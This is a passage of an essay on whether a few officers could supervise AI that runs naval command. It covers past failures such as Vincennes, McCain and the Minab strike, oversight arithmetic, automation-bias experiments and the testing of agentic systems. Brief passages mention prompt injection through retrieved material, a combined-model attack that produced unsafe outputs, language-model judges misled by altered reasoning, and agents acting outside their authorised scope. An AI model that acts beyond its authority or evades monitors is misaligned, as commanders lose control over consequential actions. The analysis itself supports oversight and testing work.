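Whether the machine worked also depends on whether its displays and controls count as part of it. The sensors were accurate, but the design made it easy for a tired crew to make mistakes. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder challenge follow a selected aircraft. Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest.

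The errors then passed up the chain of command. The ship's report that evening put the aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Crowe's first public account said it was diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements with Fogarty's findings and showed that both claims were false. Without the tapes, the crew's version might well have been accepted. Even with them, analysts couldn't extract data from the display system, so they never established what the captain and his two main advisers had done at their consoles.

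### Censure and compensation after Flight 655

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist approved most of his findings but issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the air-warfare officer for failing to make sure his reports to the captain were accurate. Crowe advised withdrawing the letter. He found no culpable conduct and argued that such a letter is meant to be private, which was hardly possible with so much publicity. The defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, took his advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported the outcome, in which nobody received a formal penalty for the 290 deaths.

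Fogarty wrote that Iran had to share responsibility because it let an airliner fly low over a battle, and Crowe gave Iran the principal responsibility. Both men were officers of the armed forces that fired the missiles, and no court ever tested their judgements. The President soon offered payments to the victims' families "for humanitarian reasons", according to a US government legal opinion, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*. The payments were to be ex gratia, meaning that the United States would not accept a legal duty to make them.

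Iran took its case to the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled before judgment. The court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1996) records the case's removal from its list on 22 February 1996. Under the court's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million, which included $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims and also settled related claims before a separate tribunal. The agreement notes America's "deep regret" but neither admits nor denies liability. Iranian families received money nearly eight years after the shooting, without any ruling on whether it had been lawful.

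### USS John S. McCain and the steering that never failed

The collision of USS John S. McCain is relevant because of how the crew lost track of which console was in control. The confusion arose on the bridge, where the crew steer the ship, rather than in the combat information centre, and nobody fired a weapon.

In the early morning of 21 August 2017, the destroyer was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the busy Singapore Strait. While the bridge team were transferring control of the engines from one touch-screen console to another, a sailor accidentally transferred control of the steering too. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported that he had lost steering. According to GlobalSpec's account of the official findings, the steering still worked, but from a different console. About three minutes later the destroyer hit the tanker. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

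The ship was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident. The more manual setting made the mistake possible, even though people tend to think of manual control as the safe option when automation causes trouble. Any plan for officers to take over from an AI has the same weakness, especially if they rarely practise and can't easily see which functions they have taken back.

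In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) and its summary, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the probable cause as the US Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The board also criticised the crew, who lost awareness of their situation and didn't follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships by radio. PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* reproduces the board's findings, including that the tanker's master could not have recognised the danger in time to avoid it and that the design of the destroyer's touch-screen controls made the operators' errors more likely.

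The same system had run for years without a major incident. gCaptain attributes this partly to sailors, who found ways to make do with equipment they poorly understood. A good safety record can therefore hide a bad design for as long as the crew compensates for it. A navy that judged a new command system by its first few years without a major incident could overlook a bad design in the same way.

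The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* called the McCain collision avoidable. The destroyer's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, and the incident effectively ended his career, according to Professional Mariner. The Navy had removed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet two days after the collision. In August 2019, officials announced that the Navy would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls.

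It is consistent to punish the captain and also blame the organisation. Prosecutors consider whether one officer neglected a duty, while the NTSB looks for ways to prevent another accident. But the two approaches lead to different remedies. Convicting Sanchez might make other captains more careful, but it couldn't change the consoles on their ships. Captains don't choose their equipment, and they have limited control over how much training a fleet gives their crews before sending them to sea.

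### USS Gettysburg fires on its own side

The Washington Times (2025) reports that on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg launched two missiles at jets from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, with which it was operating in the Red Sea. The jets were returning from a mission against Houthi forces in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken two F/A-18 fighters for Houthi anti-ship missiles. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a fighter, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire, according to Business Insider.

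The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, along with reports on other mishaps from the same deployment (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). The Navy's summary lists three contributing causes: the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group had too few chances to train together, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser lacked "forceful backup". Forceful backup means that a subordinate speaks up, and keeps speaking up, when a superior seems to be making a mistake.

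The causes given in the summary all concern people. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the 152-page investigation, adds failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training. It also mentions that the Navy has a codeword, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire, but commanders saw what was happening too late for it to help. A way to stop an engagement is useful only if somebody recognises the mistake in time.

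As on Vincennes, the crew had good reason to expect an attack and saw an approaching aircraft as the threat they had prepared for. The officer on Vincennes who raised the possibility of a commercial flight did not press it very forcefully, and a raised hand ended the exchange. An AI-run centre would have far fewer people who could object. Designers could build in a second system to check the first, but if both relied on the same sensors and assumptions about the enemy, they might well make the same mistake.

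The Navy says it has taken "appropriate accountability actions" over the incidents during the deployment. An outsider can't tell from that phrase whether anyone who set the training schedule or maintained the equipment faced consequences.

### When the data or the label was wrong

On Vincennes and McCain, the machines held correct information that people misread or couldn't easily see. In the Patriot shootings of 2003, the machines gave crews wrong information. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that classifies radar contacts automatically. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to base in Kuwait when a battery's screen showed it as an anti-radar missile coming straight at the battery. The crew challenged it electronically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

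A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radar missiles were too broad because they covered many types available around the world, when the crew needed to recognise only the threat from Iraq. The board also thought that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The soldiers formally had a role in the decision to fire, but they had little information they could use to check the system's classification.

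The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 may have involved a similar kind of trust, though the evidence is much weaker. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school at the start of the US war with Iran. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

In a public report on the strike, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding isn't binding, and a White House spokeswoman responded by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report.

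The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from a Bloomberg report citing unnamed officials, and the many articles that repeat that report don't independently confirm it. According to those officials, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Walls had separated the school from the military area by about 2017. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database.

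US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven system to prepare for the attack. The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times reports that Palantir said it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. If both accounts are accurate, staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. Palantir has since added tools that look for such inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some.

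Time was also short. Staff once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but much of this work took minutes with Maven, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site. Commanders could have used the hours Maven saved to recheck doubtful targets, but they were under orders to mount an overwhelming assault.

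It is still unclear whether AI did more than speed up the paperwork. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this is an opinion, not a finding. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. This evidence doesn't justify calling Minab an AI's mistake. Human approval of the target doesn't clear the software either, since the person who approved it may have had no sign that the record was out of date.

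Giving AI more work would probably affect these two kinds of error differently. Software that takes altitude straight from the radar removes the voice reports that misled Rogers. But if a database lists a school as a barracks, or the criteria for a missile also fit a friendly jet, automation spreads the error faster and leaves fewer people to notice it. Both kinds occurred on the Vincennes, where the crew misread accurate data about an aircraft that already carried a bad default label.

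### Who took the blame

Before the Vincennes report was public, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings attributing the error to overwrought sailors who had misread their radar data. Explanations in these cases commonly focused on the people at the consoles, though less uniformly than critics sometimes suggest, but punishment often didn't follow. The Navy convicted McCain's captain and removed a fleet commander, while the only censure over Vincennes lasted two weeks.

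Investigators have a practical reason to start with the people nearest the event, because it is usually clear who turned a key or touched a screen, and when. A decision to shorten training or leave altitude off a display can be harder to trace, since it may be years old and a committee may have made it. Some scholars use the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how an operator can absorb blame for a system they had little control over.

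Equipment changes are often better evidence of what caused an error than disciplinary records are. The Navy decided to replace McCain's touch screens, Fogarty and Crowe wanted better Aegis displays, and Palantir added checks to Maven. Each of these suggests that the earlier design could have done more to prevent the error, even where the official account or the manufacturer found no fault with the machine.

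Rogers's superiors excused him largely because he had so little time and had to rely on what his team told him. In an AI-run centre, an officer who had only a few seconds to veto an order and only the system's picture to rely on would have a better excuse than he did. If inquiries accepted that excuse, they would need to look at who had chosen the system, set its limits and decided that a few seconds were enough.

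## Could a few officers supervise an AI that issues most of the orders?

A few officers could set an AI's aims and limits, and suspend it if something went badly wrong. Whether they could also catch its individual mistakes depends on how many orders it issues, how quickly, and how good people are at spotting errors in work that looks finished. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out much of the effect of number and speed. Experiments have tested how well people spot errors, but most participants were civilians and none supervised an AI-run command centre.

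### What a supervisor needs

Supervision can prevent a mistake only if the supervisor knows what is happening, has time to act, has the authority to step in and can still change the outcome. A navy grants authority through its orders and regulations, but an officer with authority to recall a missile can't do so if the missile has no receiver. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same problem with emergency stops and rollbacks, which may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible.

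*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a slightly different set of four. Two are causal power and epistemic access, which are roughly the ability to change the outcome and knowledge of the situation. The other two are self-control and "fitting intentions", meaning that the supervisor wants to do the job properly. Both matter at sea. Babick notes that destroyer watchstanders often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks. Someone that tired may miss a problem despite having all the information and authority they need. An officer whose admiral prizes speed may also be reluctant to keep pressing "stop".

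The conditions probably affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. This finding is about feelings, but an officer who believes their actions won't matter has little reason to study the display.

### Seconds for a missile, hours for a plan

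Suppose a ship's radar stands 25 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 30 kilometres away. This figure comes from a standard approximation, which gives the maximum detection distance in kilometres as 4.12 × (√25 + √5). From there, the missile would reach the ship in about 99 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 33 seconds at 900 metres per second.

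The crew can't spend all of that time thinking. To meet the faster missile at least 5 kilometres away, an interceptor that also flies at 900 metres per second must launch within about 22 seconds of the missile's appearance. The radar needs some of those seconds to confirm the detection. The captain of Vincennes shot down an airliner even though he had more than twice the longer figure of 99 seconds.

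A radar aircraft or another ship could give earlier warning, so these are not fixed limits. But in 22 seconds an officer can press a button and do little else. For this kind of defence, officers do most of their useful supervision beforehand, when they set rules such as Aegis's doctrine statements.

A staff with six hours to consider a planned strike has about 650 times as long as a crew facing the faster missile. They can ask where a target's coordinates came from, call another headquarters or have a lawyer review the plan. An AI might produce the plan in a minute, but officers don't have to approve it that quickly. If officers in a fleet headquarters have only seconds to veto an order, that is often because somebody designed the process that way.

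### Two reviewers and 240 proposals an hour

Long deadlines don't help much if there are too many decisions. For example, if an AI proposed 240 actions an hour and each took two minutes to review properly, reviewing them all would take 480 minutes of work every hour. That would require eight people working without a break.

Two officers on watch can review 60 proposals an hour, a quarter of the total. If they catch 60% of the errors in what they review, and errors are spread evenly, they catch 15% of all errors. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, the AI makes 12 mistakes an hour and the officers stop about two of them. They could review every proposal by spending only 30 seconds on each, but they would probably catch less than 60% of the errors.

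Real numbers could be better or worse, since many orders in a fleet are routine and take a few seconds to check. Still, armed forces use AI to get more output from fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an American corps that used the Maven system with only 20 people and matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had needed over 2,000 support staff. Many of those 2,000 were presumably not checking targets, but a staff that size has far more people who might notice a problem.

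Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem for years by asking how many drones one person can control. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) cites simulations in which an operator managed from one to 12 aircraft. The number rises with the aircraft's autonomy because each one needs less attention. But an operator who can manage 12 aircraft might not notice if one of them were performing the wrong task well.

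*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers tire of repeated requests and start approving them by reflex. They can do this for a long time before anything fails, so a month without incidents is weak evidence that a navy's supervisors are still paying attention.

### Do people follow bad advice from machines?

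Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission).

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested for errors of commission among future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. After each answer, most received a recommendation and could change their minds. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Recommendations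 were right or wrong at random.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 respondents of similar age and education from a 2022 survey that used the same test in nine countries. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
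| Estimated chance of switching when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the second row are more relevant to a command centre, because the first row also counts trials in which the advice was right. The second-row estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex and background in AI. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice about half as often as the civilians.

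The cadets also switched more often when the instructions described their adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as evidence of the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice. That would matter in a command centre, because an officer who overrules a correct warning can get a ship sunk. But the measure of rejection looks inflated. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to switch. Many of the "rejections" may have been cadets sensibly keeping a right answer. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge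 that they can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but West Point's training may not have caused it. The two groups took the test three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. The cadets had also volunteered, and they did better in the practice rounds, getting 77% correct against the other group's 52%.

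The test also differed from supervising a good AI because its advisers were wrong so often that it helped to be suspicious of them. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. An AI that is right 99 times in 100 could therefore be harder to supervise than a mediocre one. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, which are a particular danger when an AI acts unless stopped, because an officer who doesn't notice a mistake won't step in to stop it.

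In the earlier 2022 survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. The advice was right or wrong at random, so switching wasn't always a mistake, but the pattern suggests that a little familiarity can make people more deferential. A navy that gave its watch officers a one-day AI course might leave them in the group most likely to switch.

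In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, and it expected to launch up to 128 in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain ran an experiment to find out how much of the redirection a computer should do. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave them a paper mock-up of the display. One version of the mock-up showed only the data, and the other also highlighted the computer's suggestions.

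Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation didn't necessarily improve performance and could produce automation bias, so they automated the choice of missile as little as possible. They were willing to let software list the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, but choosing among those could depend on information the software didn't have, such as an intelligence report that another target was about to appear. Results from students using a paper display are weak evidence about naval officers in combat, but the distinction between filtering options and choosing one is still useful.

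### Confident and wrong

The closest experiment on supervising modern AI agents comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own tests or question the agent.

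Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. If the two officers in the earlier example did no better than this, they would stop about 10% of the AI's errors. Participants spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and about six on those where they didn't, so two minutes is probably too little time to review a military order.

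A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small enough that a few different participants could have changed the result, but it suggests that a scare might not keep officers on watch alert for long.

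An observer would also find it difficult to tell who was supervising well. People who found the defects spent more of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A navy that judged its supervisors by how many clicks or queries they made could reward the wrong ones.

### Why agents are harder to supervise

Coding agents at least leave their work on the screen until someone reviews it, whereas a military agent might keep changing its assessment of the situation at sea while the officer is still reading, and pass parts of the job to other agents.

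In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) say they think agentic AI weakens four groups of assumptions behind existing military tests, including those about whether people can supervise the system. They say a supervisor needs a usable mental model of the system, including what it is likely to do next and where its competence ends.

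Such a model is hard to form because developers train these systems instead of writing out their rules, and the available methods for explaining an output give only a partial account of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that putting a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening inside it. In a command centre, that could mean giving officers direct access to the radar tracks and original reports.

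Richard and colleagues imagine an AI that maintains the picture of the sea from one watch to the next. It carries forward its own inferences along with sensor observations, and the officer coming on duty can't tell them apart. A contact that the AI guessed was a frigate at two in the morning could look like a confirmed frigate by six. In a good handover between people, the outgoing officer would say which parts were guesses.

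In another of their scenarios, an AI reorders a fleet's priorities. The new list would look the same whether the AI had responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. To find out which, the commander would have to ask for the reasons behind each change, which would take longer than the two-minute review allows.

Officers have more to supervise when AI agents delegate to one another. One agent may divide a plan among others that handle supply, strikes and reconnaissance, then merge their answers. When staff officers did that merging in conversation, they sometimes discovered that the supply plan relied on a port that the planned strikes would close. With agents, a supervisor may see only the merged result. The number of proposals also depends on how fast the software runs, so officers are likely to have the least time to review each one when the fighting is heaviest.

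Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from the properties of agents and from research on older automation. They ran no experiments, and they leave open how to test whether people can supervise such a system. There is also little evidence from practice. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly delegated small tasks, so they didn't have to watch the agent in real time and could easily review its work afterwards. A navy can't undo a missile launch after reviewing it.

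### Lost skills and lost links

Officers learn to judge plans largely by making them. If an AI makes nearly all the plans, the first supervisors will still have that experience, but their successors may not. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before their experiment, one participant said their own coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

The experiment gives some idea of how much such a loss could matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference. The experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact figures mean little. But if the pattern holds for naval planning, supervising an AI for years would be a poor substitute for planning experience.

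Skill matters most if the AI fails and people have to take over. Richard and colleagues summarise research showing that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation breaks down. Babick asks whether being without AI in a serious fight would be a liability that a crew hadn't trained for. Regular drills without AI would help, but would use some of the staff time the AI was supposed to save.

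A ship can lose contact with shore even when its AI works perfectly, either because an enemy jams the link or because the ship stays silent to avoid revealing its position. If the AI on board takes direction from officers ashore, the navy has to decide in advance what it should do when the link is lost. If the AI may act unless the officers stop it, jamming prevents them from stopping it, whereas an AI that needs approval for each action can't act at all while the link is jammed.

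A sensible compromise would let the AI keep defending the ship when it loses contact, but not start new attacks. The War on the Rocks article proposes that commanders build trust in agents by watching how they perform without contact. Such trials are worth running, but an exercise can't include everything an enemy might do during a real loss of contact.

### Can training, design and selective review fix this?

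Defenders of supervised AI can reply that officers need not review every order, just as admirals do not check everything their captains do. With training and good displays, officers could save their attention for the decisions that matter.

The West Point results suggest that training could help, but don't prove it. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had performed. Practice may explain some of the gain, but the result still suggests that officers should regularly learn which of their approvals were mistakes. Many military units don't get this feedback quickly. The participants' confidence barely changed between the rounds, so they still couldn't tell when they had missed something.

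Training has limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users but concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Training also cannot give a crew more than 33 seconds. According to Richard and colleagues, the time available is one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over from a remote system, and often matters more than their experience.

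Richard and colleagues report that showing users more about what a system is doing tends to improve their awareness and performance. The results vary between tasks, though, and explanations can make over-reliance worse if they are hard to follow or make a wrong answer sound plausible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that supervisors need a job that feels meaningful and that they can master. No two people could do the job well if a navy gave them 240 proposals an hour to review.

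Selective review offers the largest gain in theory. In the earlier example, two officers reviewed a quarter of the proposals and caught 15% of the errors. If a sorting rule put 80% of the serious errors into that quarter, the same officers would catch 48% of them. Such a rule is hard to find. If the AI sends people only the cases it rates as uncertain, they will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. For example, it may not rate a case as uncertain when its record of a building is out of date.

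Sorting the orders by consequence is safer. Officers could review every order that authorises force, sends forces into another country's waters or can't be reversed, and take a random sample of the rest to find out what they are missing. They should also record how often they reject a proposal and why, as Richard and colleagues recommend. A falling rejection rate could mean that the AI has improved or that the officers have stopped looking. Planting a few known errors among the proposals would help to show which.

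This approach is reasonable, but the experiments here don't test it in a command centre. It also works only if the officers can keep up with the consequential orders. At two minutes per order, two officers could review 60 an hour, and a navy could make the AI hold the rest until an officer was free. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth having. A fleet headquarters planning tomorrow's operations could usually accept the delay, but a ship with an incoming missile 30 kilometres away could not.

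## Can an AI command system be tested well enough to be trusted?

If officers can review only some of an AI's orders, the navy has to decide beforehand, mostly from tests, that the rest will be acceptable. Current tests could probably support that decision for an agent with a narrow job, firm limits and close monitoring. They can't yet support a general claim that an agentic system will run a command centre well. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed military testing practice in August 2026, don't think more tests would be enough to fix this. They think the main weakness is in the reasoning that links test results to behaviour in service.

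### Claims, evidence and argument

Engineers call the full justification for accepting a system an assurance case. It consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from observing the system, and an argument that this evidence supports the claim about the system in service.

Suppose a navy claims that its AI will label fewer than one airliner in 1,000 as hostile. Testers show it 3,000 simulated airliners and it labels none of them hostile. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in 1,000. This result supports the claim only if the simulated flights resemble real ones. If every simulated airliner ran on time over a quiet sea, the test would be a poor guide to how the AI would label one that took off late and flew towards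 a gun battle, as Iran Air Flight 655 did.

Richard and colleagues also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system. Testing produces data, and evaluation compares the data with criteria. Someone outside the test organisation usually makes the fielding decision, and also weighs military need, cost and schedule. A navy might reasonably accept a system with known gaps if going without it would be worse, but whoever decides needs to know what the gaps are.

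The review screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. It identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, and argues that agentic AI weakens all of them. One is that people can supervise the system. The other seven concern specifiability (whether testers can say in advance what the system might do), stability (whether it stays the same) and composability (whether tests of its parts predict how the whole will behave).

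The research relies on public documents and a dozen interviews, so secret programmes may already deal with some of these problems. Most of the weaknesses are inferred from how agents work rather than from failures observed in a command centre.

### Deciding what to test

Testers can't try every possible input, so they group inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try a few from each group. This works only if all the inputs in a group do produce the same kind of behaviour.

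In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent reassigns units as a campaign develops. It moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also moves the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force goes into action, which would leave the force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester could classify both moves as "unit reassignment", test only the harmless one and pass the whole group.

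An agent also works in long chains of steps, and testers who check only the final plan can miss an unsafe action along the way. Errors accumulate over these steps, so high accuracy on single steps is weak evidence of reliability on a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). Real agents may do better than this because they can notice and repair some mistakes.

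Testers normally choose a system's inputs, but an AI agent finds many of its own. An agent that maintains a task group's picture of the sea decides which radars, aircraft and allied networks to query. If testers simulate worse weather and the agent switches sources in response, they will struggle to tell whether the weather or the change of sources affected its performance. The agent must also identify the gaps in its picture, and it won't look for information to fill a gap it has missed.

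An enemy can exploit this freedom by planting instructions in material the agent is likely to retrieve, because language models don't reliably distinguish information from commands. Checking that a message has the right format wouldn't stop such an attack.

The system's connections can also change. In another scenario, an ally's agent, with its own rules of engagement and chain of authority, joins a coalition network during an operation. The list of systems the testers certified is then out of date, and it may be less clear which country is responsible for a decision that both systems influenced.

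### Keeping test results current

Richard and colleagues describe two staffs who give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans. Neither staff has made a mistake; the plans diverge because small differences early in the agent's work affect each later step. Officers can judge each plan on its merits, but they need to know how widely the agent's plans vary before they can judge the agent.

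If an agent remembers earlier trials, its failure rate is harder to measure, because the 3/*n* rule requires independent trials. Suppose testers run 300 trials without a failure, which seems to put the failure rate below 1%. If the trials came in 30 batches of ten, and the trials in each batch tended to succeed or fail together, the testers might have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 10%.

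Armed forces usually keep test evidence current by freezing the software and retesting it after any declared change. But an agent with a persistent memory can change without anyone declaring it. The agent that passes its own guesses from one watch to the next would have the same version number in its sixth week as in its first, so the navy would see no reason in its records to retest it. Freezing the agent's memory would prevent this, but would also remove the continuity between watches that made it useful.

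Tests also need a fixed goal, which is a problem if an agent can reorder a fleet's priorities by itself. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal drift, but Richard and colleagues found no established standard for telling drift from sensible adaptation.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Engineers normally test components first and then test the connections between them. They can do this efficiently because a written specification defines what each component will send to the next. Between language-model agents, the connection consists of what one agent writes and how the next interprets it.

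Richard and colleagues give an example in which separate agents plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. The plans may each be sound but rest on different assumptions about where forces are and when events happen. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal this conflict, because it arises only when another agent combines the plans.

In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, an attacker used two apparently safe models together and obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a command system, but it shows that two safe components can be unsafe in combination.

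Testing the whole system is necessary but may not show whether it can be trusted. In a comparison that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester comparing two such designs could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

A system can therefore genuinely pass every test and still go to sea in a form that nobody has tested. Suppose a planning agent passes 300 trials in March. By June it has accumulated three months of memories and started using a new source of weather reports, and an allied agent has joined the network. The March results are still accurate for the agent as it was then, and the navy has followed its procedures, but nobody has tested the agent since these changes.

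The Department of War has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. It could keep that promise fully and still have this problem. Developers have had difficulty testing even their own models, and in 2026 they disclosed that agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

### Narrower claims that testing could support

Richard and colleagues think testers could still support four narrower kinds of claim, if the methods mature.

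One claim that testing could support is that an agent is fit for a particular job under stated conditions, called a bounded mission envelope. Developers of driverless cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is suitable for, then test a sample of those conditions. A navy might approve an agent to route supply ships in a named area, using listed sources of data and with no authority over weapons. The approval would not apply outside that envelope. Testing is harder at sea than on a road because an enemy has good reason to push the fleet into conditions the testers didn't cover.

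Another approach is to judge whether every step the agent took was correct. Testers would record which sources it consulted, which tools it used and in what order. They could then check that it had consulted a list of protected sites before proposing targets, even if the final list of targets looked fine. This produces far more material than people can read, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. But in one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judges' rate of false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to explore and sort test results, but not to certify a system.

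Engineers can also put ordinary software between the agent and the fleet to check each important action before it takes effect. For example, it could block any order to enter another country's waters unless an officer had authorised it. This seems the most promising of the four, because engineers can test the checker, and sometimes prove that it follows its rules, without predicting what the model will do. The checker works only for limits that somebody can state precisely, such as "do not enter this area", and not for instructions like "respect the commander's intent". It also needs correct data, because a rule against attacking schools would not protect a school that the database listed as a military site.

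Finally, testers could measure how much an agent's results vary by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, then reporting the spread as well as the average. Two agents might both succeed 90% of the time across ten kinds of task. A commander could avoid the failures of an agent that always failed at the same kind of task by not giving it that task, but would have no safe task to give an agent whose failures were spread unpredictably across all ten. The measurements would also give the navy a baseline for noticing when an agent starts to behave differently in service.

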